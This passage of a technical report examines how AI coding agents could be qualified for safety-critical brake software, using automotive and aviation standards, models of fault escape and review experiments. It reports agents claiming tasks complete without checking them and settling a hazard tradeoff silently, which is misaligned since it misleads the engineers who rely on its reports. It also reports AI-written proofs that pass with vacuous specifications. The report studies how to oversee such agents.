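| 3. The tool could miss an error, but its result justifies nothing beyond the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

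DO-330, a companion document modelled on DO-178C, lists the objectives for each TQL. Rapita Systems compares the rigour at TQL-1, the strictest, with that of Level A flight software. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to state what the tool must do in the project and show that it does it. Fully verifying a tool's output removes the need to qualify the tool, but Slotosch and colleagues point out that later steps that might catch only some of its errors do not lower the TQL.

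IEC 61508, the industrial standard, sorts development tools into three classes. The examples come from *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation by an engineer at the certification company UL Solutions.

| Class | Effect on the software | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code |
| T2 | Supports testing or verification, and could fail to reveal a defect | Coverage tool; static analyser |
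| T3 | Produces output that can contribute to the executable code | Optimising compiler |

A team must have evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Slotosch and colleagues observe that the standard classifies each tool in isolation, so extra checks cannot change a T3 tool's class. EL-Sayed finds a gap in the treatment of T1 tools, which need neither qualification nor a risk analysis, even where their errors could affect safety. An agent that only drafted requirements might therefore count as T1, although the fault in the van began with an incomplete requirement.

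The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed described it in November 2024, moves closer to the car standard. It distinguishes errors that the user can detect in the tool's direct output, errors that can be detected only in data derived from that output, and errors that neither check covers. For a code-generating tool in the most critical use, the required confidence in the tool itself is grade 1 in the first case, grade 3 in the second and grade 4 in the third. Reading or analysing an agent's source code would therefore count for more than testing the program built from it.

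### The brake-pressure agent, classified twice

The agent that changed the van's pressure cap wrote a requirement, code and tests for an ASIL D function. A mistake in any of them could reach the product, so the agent's tool impact is TI2 and its TCL depends on how reliably its mistakes are detected. Slotosch and colleagues list what could go wrong, match each error to a check, and rate the tool by the error the checks cover least well. The ratings in this example are illustrative judgements.

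| Possible error | Checks under full review | Rating | Checks if people approve only the release | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement omits loss of the load signal | Independent review of the requirement; fault-injection tests designed by a person | TD1 | The agent's own tests | TD3 |
| The code departs from the requirement | Human inspection; static analysis; tests by another engineer | TD1 | Review by another agent; static analysis; the agent's own tests | TD2 |
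| The tests are too weak to expose a fault | Human review of the tests; coverage measurement; seeded faults | TD1 | Coverage measurement | TD3 |
| The agent edits files outside the request | Human comparison of old and new versions | TD1 | Automatic block on edits to other files | TD1 |

If people review all of the agent's output, the agent is at TCL1, and the maker can use it without qualification, however unreliable it is by itself. If people approve only the release, the same agent is at TCL3. The confidence came from the checkpoints, so a maker who removes them has to qualify the agent for ASIL D work instead.

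The maker could also replace human review with other checks, because ISO 26262 does not require a human to perform the detecting check. The automatic block on stray edits keeps its TD1 rating even if nobody monitors it. A test rig that cuts every input signal in turn would expose the lost load signal without anyone reading the code. A check for a hazard that nobody thought to include is much harder to automate.

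Human review does not guarantee a TD1 rating. The maker has to show grounds for high confidence that the reviewers would catch the agent's errors. If they approve its output after only a glance, the agent does not qualify for TCL1.

Under the aviation rules, an agent that wrote Level A code would need TQL-1 if its output went unverified. An agent that only reviewed code would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the maker also used its findings to justify dropping other checks. If a maker could qualify the reviewing agent, its review would count towards verifying the other agent's code, and the code-writing agent might not need qualification. The reviewing agent is therefore the more promising one to qualify. But the rules for TQL-5 assume a tool with a well-defined job, such as measuring coverage, and it is unclear how an authority would treat an agent whose job is to notice anything wrong.

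### What blocks qualification of an agent

*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) lists several obstacles to qualifying AI tools. It is a set of slides for a workshop of ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. An AI tool's results are probabilistic, which fits poorly with qualification processes built around predictable tools. Charrier also asks how the developer trained the AI and whether anyone can estimate its rates of false alarms and missed errors or explain how it reached a decision.

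Varying output is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. A maker can fix the settings so that the same request usually produces the same code. But this does little to show that the agent will handle the next request correctly, since a small change of wording can lead to a different design.

Model changes are a harder problem. EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires qualification of each new version of a support tool. Sightsys, which sells compiler testing, explains that even changing a compiler's settings or target processor alters its qualification state. For an agent, the equivalent settings would include the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and the documents it can read. A vendor that updates a hosted model could immediately invalidate the qualification evidence. The maker can avoid this by running a fixed model on its own machines, but it would miss later improvements.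 LHP, a consultancy that treats AI workflows as tools under ISO 26262, would not accept even a correct artefact in a safety case if it came from an undated session with no record of the prompt or the model.

A long record of good results would also take a great deal of work to build. EL-Sayed gives a formula for software that has run without failure. If *t* is the failure-free running time and *T* is the mean time to failure that the maker wants to claim, then

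confidence = 1 − e^(−t/T).

To claim a mean of one million hours between failures with 95 per cent confidence, the maker needs about three million hours without a failure. The same reasoning applies to code changes if each has the same independent chance of containing a fault. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent puts a dangerous fault into fewer than one change in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 changes in a row without one. At 2,000 changes a year that takes 15 years, and a new model restarts the count. Someone would also have to check all 30,000 changes well enough to know they were sound, which is the work the maker hoped to avoid. ISO 26262 sets no such number for confidence from use, and a maker could use a smaller sample to support a weaker claim.

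The most fundamental obstacle is that the agent's task is open-ended. To validate a tool, the maker tests it against requirements that state how it should behave. Nobody can write a complete set of requirements for an agent that must turn any engineering request into suitable software. If a request leaves something out, as the van's did, there may be no agreed answer to test against. The maker can narrow the job to one with a testable specification, such as only converting approved formulas into code or only writing tests from a fixed template. Slotosch and colleagues count such limits on a tool's inputs or functions as a legitimate way to prevent errors. The narrower agent is less useful, but it could plausibly be qualified.

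### The position of regulators and standards committees

In a discussion paper on AI tools for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European aviation regulator wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). If a company relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

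This largely carries DO-178C's existing approach over to AI, and it supports the reasoning in the van example. It does not settle whether the verifier must be a person. A reviewer who samples the code or reads a summary has not "fully" verified it. "Independently" would probably exclude an agent that checks its own work, but the paper gives no test for whether two agents built on the same model are independent. EASA also warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper sets out a position and is not binding.

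The international committees have made a start on more detailed rules. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, covers AI that developers use to build safety functions as well as AI inside the product. Its usage levels B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development, for example in an offline support tool. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

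- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

The report says deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, but it does not classify coding agents specifically. If an agent is Class III, a maker has no recognised way to justify trusting it directly. But the C code it writes is still ordinary software, which engineers can verify by established methods. The report therefore says more about how hard it is to trust the agent than about whether its code is acceptable.

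A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Part 1 covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, from the June 2026 workshop, listed the specification as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A maker can use the drafts to prepare, but cannot yet cite them as an agreed basis for approval.

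### A toolchain with few people in it

Oscar Slotosch, who led the study of the 37 tools, has since applied the same approach to AI. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a chain of tools for the software part of ISO 26262 in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and tests, and carries out reviews. The proposal classifies every AI tool and checks its output with conventional measures, such as static analysis and code coverage. It keeps human interventions to a minimum. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical, with no practical experience of implementing it.

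Charrier, who works for the embedded software company Wind River, concludes more cautiously that "until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Charrier asks whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement. Slotosch tries to avoid that question by surrounding the AI with conventional checks, which the car standard's TCL scheme allows.

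The design is weakest against omissions like the one in the van's requirement, which static analysis and coverage would both miss and an AI reviewer might miss too. If a maker can involve people at only a few points, it should choose the requirements, the hazard analysis and the choice of tests. Slotosch's approach looks strongest for the code, which conventional tools can check against a clear requirement.

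### The comparison with compilers

Compilers are the obvious precedent for trusting output that nobody reads line by line, though that trust is partial. Aviation teams normally leave the compiler unqualified and test the compiled program against its requirements. At Level A, if the compiler adds object code that the team cannot trace to the source, the team must verify that code separately.

The evidence can also be modest. EL-Sayed shows a sample justification for a SIL 2 product in which the evidence for the compiler is that it is highly regarded and that the developers have used it successfully on many projects.

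Other parts of the case for compilers are much stronger. A published language standard defines what each valid program means, so testers can work out the correct result in advance and build large suites of conformance tests. Many projects use the same compiler version, which helps expose its bugs. Sightsys argues that a defect-free compiler is practically unachievable, so the realistic aim is one with known defects that engineers can work around. Tests of the finished product also catch many of the remaining errors. Slotosch and colleagues judged that an error the compiler introduced into the product code would very likely show up when testers compared the product's outputs with reference values.

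They also found an exception. The same compiler builds both the product and the test program, so a defect in it could corrupt the test and hide a fault in the product. One remedy is to repeat the tests with a different compiler before release, but Slotosch and colleagues warn that the two compilers may share a component and therefore a defect. This problem is greater for two agents built on the same language model.

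An agent could match much of this record. Its maker can freeze the version, run it on a standard set of tasks after every change, publish its known weaknesses and test the compiled result. But agents have no equivalent of the language standard. A compiler translates decisions that someone has already made and written down, whereas the van's agent had to decide what should happen when the load signal disappeared, and it did so by default, without telling anyone.

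A qualified code generator is a closer precedent for an agent than a compiler is, because it turns an engineer's model of the design into source code. Rapita Systems describes how a team using one can test the model and cut back on verifying the generated code. An agent could play a similar role if people first approved complete requirements in a precise notation and a separate tool then proved that the code met them. The maker would need to qualify the proof checker but not the agent. People would still have to judge whether the requirements were right.

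### Granting autonomy by risk or by evidence

Several recent proposals would vary the review rule by task instead of applying the same rule to every task. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how easily people can observe that output. Impact and observability roughly correspond to the ratings for tool impact and error detection in the car safety standard ISO 26262. Autonomy has no direct counterpart in the standard and matters there only through its effect on those two ratings.

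Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, turns risk into a sorting rule for coding tasks, with banking as the example. The rule considers whether the code affects a function for which the regulator demands human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. Tasks then go into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** a person approves the approach before the agent writes code, and approves deployment afterwards.
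- **Tier 2:** the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves deployment.
- **Tier 3:** the agent's work goes live automatically, with monitoring and human intervention if something looks wrong.

The van's pressure cap would belong in Tier 1 if the maker listed braking as a regulated function. Even then, the scheme is less strict than reviewing the requirements, code and tests at separate checkpoints.

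Kang's rule is meant never to reduce oversight as risk rises, but the published procedure can do so. An internal task goes to Tier 1 if a regulated function depends on it directly. If the same task also faces customers directly, the procedure assigns it to Tier 2, which has less oversight, before checking the dependency. This early assignment can also skip the check for uncertain classifications. Reordering the steps would fix both faults, but they show why a maker would need to verify the sorting rule as carefully as any other safety tool.

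Kang estimates that the scheme would keep 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of ungoverned agents, with a central figure of 91. These numbers come from a model with assumed inputs, not from any deployment. The central case assumes that 70 per cent of tasks are in Tier 3 at 98 per cent of full speed, 20 per cent in Tier 2 at 85 per cent, and 10 per cent in Tier 1 at 55 per cent:

0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.10 × 55 ≈ 91.

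The promised saving depends largely on having plenty of low-risk work, and brake software would have a very different mix of tasks. If 60 per cent were in Tier 1, 30 per cent in Tier 2 and 10 per cent in Tier 3, the same speeds would give a saving of about 68 per cent. If all were in Tier 1, the saving would be 55 per cent.

Kang would let a task type move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, provided that monitoring finds no anomalies, reviewers reject fewer than 5 per cent of changes and the compliance team agrees. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence for safety-critical work. Even if monitoring caught every fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as one deployment in seven, at 95 per cent confidence.

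Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, base an agent's autonomy on its record. They studied 45 sessions between a developer and a coding agent, and estimated that 23 per cent of the agent's code-editing episodes ended with no independent check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them with no check in between. The data come from one developer and one agent product, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

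Their proposal has five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, with an evidence gate before each increase. An agent may hand back work without having each step approved only if it has verified every claim of completion or flagged the claim as unverified. Unattended deployment also requires signed records of where each artefact came from, a history that auditors can replay, and completion judged by tests with known answers. If a model upgrade worsens the results, the agent automatically loses its level. This handles model changes better than a one-time approval would, but the agent loses its level only after someone has measured the decline.

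The prototype is not ready to operate such gates. It detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. Khan and K S list this as one of the first things to fix.

A gate can also accept a passing test as evidence for more than the test shows. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that each type of evidence may support only certain claims, and only for the exact version of the software and the rules that it examined. Under this scheme, if the agent changed the cap function after the tests, the old results would not count for the new version. A unit test also could not establish that a person authorised the release, and a review by a language model could not establish organisational independence. An evidence gate built this way could stop the van's update until someone with the right authority had approved that exact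 version.

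## Models of what is lost when a checkpoint is removed

A team considering dropping a checkpoint needs to know what kinds of faults the remaining checks would miss, and how many. One useful model divides the causes of a bad release into three gaps. Another counts the faults that get past a series of checks. Neither is a measurement of real projects, so their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions.

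### Three gaps between an accepted program and a safe one

Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop in which a developer or agent revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it. The evaluator can be a test suite, a reviewer, a proof checker or a mixture of these. It judges *P* against written requirements *R*, under a model *M* of the environment where the software will run (*M* has nothing to do with language models). The loop ends when

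E(P, R, M) = pass.

The loop does not include the stakeholders' intent *I* (what the people responsible for the product actually want from it) or the real world *W*. Since *R* only approximates *I*, and *M* only approximates *W*, an accepted program can still behave unacceptably.

| Gap | Where the mismatch lies | Example in the brake-pressure function |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Between *R* and *I* | *R* makes the cap rise with the load, but does not cover an unknown load |
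| Model gap | Between *M* and *W* | The test rig always supplies a fresh load reading, but a corroded connector in a real van can cut the signal |
| Evaluation gap | Between *E*'s verdict and whether *P* really meets *R* under *M* | The tests try an empty, a half-full and a full van, and miss an arithmetic overflow at a load in between |

Besides omission, Krentsel and colleagues list ambiguity, conflict and change as sources of requirement gaps. "Full van" might mean a full cargo space or the heaviest legal load. A requirement for harder braking may conflict with the limit that protects against unwanted braking. A requirement that suited the original van may be wrong once the maker sells a version that tows.

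The same fault can escape through different gaps, depending on what the team wrote down. In the van example, the code keeps using the last load reading after the signal drops out. If *R* requires the cap to always leave enough pressure for an emergency stop, but *M* assumes fresh load readings, the fault escapes through the model gap. If *M* includes signal loss, but *R* only requires the cap to follow the last reading received, the code satisfies *R* and the fault escapes through the requirement gap. An automated test or proof could catch the fault only if *R* requires enough pressure at all times and *M* includes signal loss, because only then does the code break a written requirement under a condition the team has considered. The van example lacked both, so adding just one would not have been enough.

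### Why a proof closes only the evaluation gap

A formal proof of the cap function would establish a statement of this form:

for every execution that *M* admits, the behaviour of *P* satisfies *R*.

This is much stronger than a test result because it covers every load in the permitted range. If the proof method is sound and the proof checker works correctly, the overflow could not survive. But neither *I* nor *W* appears in the statement. If *M* contains only fresh readings, the proof succeeds for code that mishandles a lost signal. Engineers can add signal loss to *M* once they think of it, but they cannot discover what *M* omits by reasoning within *M*.

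AI-written proofs show how wide the requirement gap can be. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against formal statements about what it should do. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method on short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no statement of what the result should be. For these programs, the verifier checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

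Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, in which every proof had to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5 per cent of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8 per cent in another still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification asks only for a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the proof. They do not attribute every failure to a weak specification. A brake maker would also have engineers examine the specification, which nobody did for these benchmark programs.

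There is similar evidence for the model gap. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes a study of three verified systems in which researchers found 16 bugs, all caused by violated assumptions. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, adds that the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. The 16 bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the code that connected the verified parts to everything else.

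### Whether people must stay in the outer loop

Krentsel and colleagues add an outer loop to narrow the requirement and model gaps. In this loop, people and agents collect evidence of misbehaviour before and after release, and use it to revise *R*, *M* or *E* before the inner loop runs again. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people must stay in the outer loop for the foreseeable future.

The case for keeping a human checkpoint depends largely on how people form intentions. People often cannot state a rule until they see something break it, and they change their minds when they see how a product behaves. Nobody can show them every possible situation in advance. An AI stand-in trained on their past judgements might match all of those judgements and still disagree with them on the next case.

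These limits make it hard for an agent to know what people want, but they also make it hard for people to write down what they want or notice what is missing. A brake engineer who reads the van's incomplete requirement may not think of a lost load signal either. Krentsel and colleagues accept that human reviewers who rely on the same documents as the agent can have the same blind spots. Noticing an omission also may not require a person. The published analysis of hydraulic brakes already lists stale data as a cause of failure, so an agent told to work through that list might raise the question more reliably than a tired engineer would.

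Someone must still decide how to handle the omission. When the load is unknown, the software could assume the van is full, which permits more pressure and makes unwanted braking more dangerous. Or it could assume the van is empty and risk braking too weakly in an emergency. Either choice trades one hazard against another on behalf of people who may be hurt. Krentsel and colleagues say that agents lack the authority to make such choices. This is their best argument, because it concerns responsibility and would still apply to an agent that never made a technical mistake.

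People have a smaller role in narrowing the model gap. This takes evidence from the real world, such as the result of unplugging the load sensor in a van while someone loads it. Agents and instruments can gather most of that evidence, but a person still has to decide how many vans receive an update first and what would halt the rollout.

In a few bounded cases, both gaps can close completely. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder that only has to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. The requirement and the model can both be complete for that property, though not for timing or heat. Part of the cap function is similar. Once engineers have approved a table of caps for every valid load, an agent could write the lookup code and prove it correct without anyone reading it. A person would still need to decide how to handle missing or implausible readings, because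 that part isn't bounded in the same way.

### Counting the faults that escape

The three gaps say nothing about how many faults get through. For that, suppose a release contains *N* faults and goes through *k* checks, each with a miss rate *m*, the share of faults it fails to find. If the checks are independent, a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then

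escaped faults = N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

The figures in this example are invented. A release starts with 40 faults.

| Check | Share found | Miss rate | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 60% | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Static analysis | 30% | 0.7 | 11.2 |
| Integration tests | 50% | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Human review | 60% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

About 2.2 faults escape with human review and 5.6 without it, so dropping the review multiplies the escapes by 2.5.

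The maker could get back to 2.2 without the reviewer by improving the unit tests until they found 84 per cent of faults, or by adding any other independent check that found 60 per cent. Since agents can write tests cheaply, a maker who believed the checks were independent would have little reason to keep the reviewer.

### When the checks share a misreading

Now suppose 10 of the 40 faults come from a requirement that the agent misread, and that it used the same misreading to write the tests and set up the analysis. The automated checks find none of these ten, because the code matches the misreading. The person still finds 60 per cent of them. Detection rates for the other 30 faults are unchanged.

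| | Ordinary faults escaping (of 30) | Misreadings escaping (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human review | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Without human review | 4.2 | 10.0 | 14.2 |

Dropping the review still multiplies the number of escaped faults by 2.5, because the reviewer is assumed to find the same share of both kinds of fault. But 8.5 extra faults now escape instead of 3.4, and more automated checking of the same kind cannot make up for the lost review. Even if the tests and analysis caught every ordinary fault, all ten misreadings would escape.

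Some of the increase has a duller explanation. The automated checks find fewer faults overall in this version, because they find none of the ten. To isolate the effect of the shared misreading, keep each check's overall score where it was. Unit tests then find 24 of the 30 ordinary faults, static analysis finds 12 and integration tests find 20. Without a person, the number that escape is

30 × 0.2 × 0.6 × ⅓ + 10 = 11.2.

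That is twice the 5.6 expected if the checks were independent, although each check has the same score as before. A maker who measured each check separately and multiplied the results would predict only half the escapes.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the general rule. Each fault *i* has its own probability θ(i) of getting past a given check. For a randomly chosen fault and two checks A and B,

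P(both miss it) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B. Repeating the same check, such as with a second pass by the same reviewing agent, adds less than it would if the two passes missed faults independently, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

The covariance can also be negative, if each check is good at finding what the other misses. In a railway signalling experiment cited as an illustration by Littlewood and colleagues, code checking and testing together would have missed an estimated 17.9 per cent of the faults in one program, compared with 21.7 per cent if the two had been independent. In another program the figures were almost equal. The rule is the same for human and automated checks, and the result depends on whether they miss the same faults.

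A person therefore adds most by working from different information. If the reviewer in the invented case sees only the agent's account of the requirement and finds just 10 per cent of the misreadings, 10.7 faults escape, not much better than the 14.2 that escape with no human checkpoint. If a person instead approves the agent's reading of the requirement before it writes any code, catches 60 per cent of the misreadings, and never looks at the code, 8.2 faults escape. This early checkpoint prevents six escapes, compared with 8.5 for full review. It works only if the agent writes down its interpretation first, since the checkpoint would miss a misreading that appears only in the code.

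The assumption that the agent's tests miss every misreading is pessimistic. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that AI-written tests caught about 14 per cent of faults when the model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25 per cent when it wrote them independently. The study used short Python problems and faults chosen because they were hard to find. Still, the result suggests that the dependence is real but partial, and that a maker can reduce it by not showing the code to the agent that writes the tests.

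Comparing separate attempts can also help. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid AI-written tests and found that 28 checked for behaviour that the specification did not require. Checking such tests against independently generated code filters some of them out, because the two attempts do not always contain the same mistake. But neither remedy does much about the van's fault, because every attempt would start from the same incomplete requirement.

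The 60 per cent assumed for the person may be too high. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that programmers are bad at judging the statements of expected results that AI models write for tests. A reviewer who approves the agent's tests by judging such statements might catch few of the misreadings.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

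Extensive testing of the finished software could, in principle, make up for a missing review. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use" [Measuring Software]*, confirms the rule of thumb used in the earlier calculation of failure-free running, that 95 per cent confidence requires about three times the target interval without a failure. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, that is 30,000 hours, which 100 test rigs could complete in under two weeks.

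For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the maker needs three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one rig. The target comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe it as the most frequently quoted limit for catastrophic failures, although as written it excluded software faults. They do not consider it extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

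Other calculations give similar results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of running a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000.

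Faster computers make this much testing less impractical than it was in 1993. If 1,000 emulators each ran the software at 1,000 times normal speed, they would cover three billion hours in about four months. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. If the emulators never cut the load signal, three billion simulated hours will provide no evidence about what happens when that signal fails. The testers would have a very precise answer about *M* but would not have narrowed the model gap.

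Changes to the software make the problem worse. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see running the changed software for a long time as the only way to gain high confidence that it hasn't. A team whose agent changes the brake software every day would never run any version long enough to gain that confidence.

Another idea is to have several agents write separate versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot establish that such a system is reliable enough. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the maker could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment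 by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence predicted.

### What human review and other prior evidence can add

Nobody has demonstrated that human review can deliver a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard of the time, which set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters did not trust the available ways of estimating them. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in safety standards work. They were astonished that users of the industrial standard IEC 61508 had not agreed on what following it proved about a system's reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that guidance within IEC 61508 treats ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate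 by testing.

Given the escape arithmetic, review alone is also unlikely to close the gap between the failure rate that testing can demonstrate and the target. In the invented example, review cuts the number of faults by a factor of 2.5, but a maker who can demonstrate one failure in 100,000 hours by testing is a factor of 10,000 short of the target of one in a billion hours.

However, counting faults may undervalue review, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing under normal conditions would almost never find these faults, but a reviewer can spot a missing branch however rarely the program needs it. This is the best statistical argument for review, and it applies equally to static analysis, proof and any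 other automated method that can find faults too rare for testing.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant faults. As an invented example of combining this evidence with testing, suppose the development evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that the cap function is fault-free, and that a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 hours on average. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of perfection rises to over 99.9 per cent. But if a faulty version would fail only once in 100 million hours, the same test leaves the probability at almost exactly 90 per cent. When a fault would cause failures this rarely, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test.

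We can estimate a checkpoint's contribution to that earlier evidence from the miss rates. Suppose the number of faults a change introduces follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. If the checks are independent, the chance that no fault survives is 95 per cent with human review and 87 per cent without. If a quarter of the faults are shared misreadings, these figures fall to 87 and 70 per cent. Even in the best of these cases, one change in 20 still has a fault.

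A good track record gives less assurance than makers might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 95 per cent after 20 successes. The calculation assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones. A maker who replaces its programmers with an agent, or removes a reviewer, has changed the method and cannot assume the old record still applies.

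Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate about software depends on the system and the evidence available, so no single number applies to all software. It is much easier to build a case for a small, isolated cap function than for a whole brake controller. Designers can also set a lower reliability requirement for the software. Under 1991 draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any system that had to be safer needed separate protection. If the van had a mechanical device that guaranteed enough pressure for an emergency stop whatever the software commanded, the maker could set a target for the cap function that testing can demonstrate.

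## Experiments on human and automated review

The escape arithmetic assumed that a human reviewer finds 60 per cent of faults, and its results depended heavily on whether the automated checks shared the agent's misreadings. Experiments have so far produced much better evidence about shared errors than about how many faults a person finds in an agent's code.

### What people find when they read code

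Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described the method at IBM. According to *The End of Code Review*, a Fagan inspection had separate stages for planning, preparation, the inspection itself, rework and follow-up, and could take up to three per cent of a project's effort. Most software teams now use a much lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a small change on screen when they have time and leave comments. The inspection that ISO 26262 recommends for brake software is closer to Fagan's method, so results from ordinary code review may understate what such an inspection can achieve.

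The evidence on lightweight code review is mixed. *The End of Code Review* cites Microsoft researchers who concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. It also cites a study that found fewer defects after release where review coverage was higher. But careful teams may both review more and write better code, so the correlation doesn't show that the reviews reduced defects. The programmer Mark Seemann (2026) takes a more favourable view of the research in *Releasing AI-generated software*, noting that some studies rank code review among the more effective ways to catch bugs, although it still misses some.

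Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many faults the code contained, but a company's records list only the faults that someone eventually found. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught 500 of them before the project accepted the change, and the other 500 were found later. The paper states that humans alone catch 50 per cent of the bugs, but that figure largely follows from the decision to sample 500 of each kind. A sample of 800 bugs caught in review and 200 found later would have given 80 per cent.

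The same data are more useful for comparing types of fault. The human reviewers did better than AI review agents on problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. Severe bugs matter more in a brake controller, so this result counts against relying on human reviewers alone.

### How an AI author affects the reviewer

People who work with automated aids tend to rely on them too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms. People accept the machine's errors, and they miss problems it doesn't flag. The delivery van's fault makes the second form likely, because the agent reported that every test passed and didn't mention the load signal.

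People can also distrust a machine for poor reasons. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals up to 75 minutes to work through four real security flaws. For each flaw, participants read two patches, rated whether each removed the flaw without breaking anything else, and chose one. The researchers then told some participants that a person had written their chosen patch and an AI the other, and told others the reverse. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches.

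Participants were somewhat more likely to switch to a patch once they believed a person had written it, and a few admitted that this was their reason. Most ignored the label. Those who switched had learned nothing new about the code, so their distrust did not mean they had examined it more closely. The experiment measured which patch people preferred, and both patches in each pair had passed the relevant tests, so it does not show how often people detect faults. Practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reported that believing an AI wrote a change alters their grounds for approving it.

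An AI assistant may not help human reviewers find more serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written review comments. The comments redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, without saving any time. Automation bias could explain this, but the assistant may also have missed the serious faults itself.

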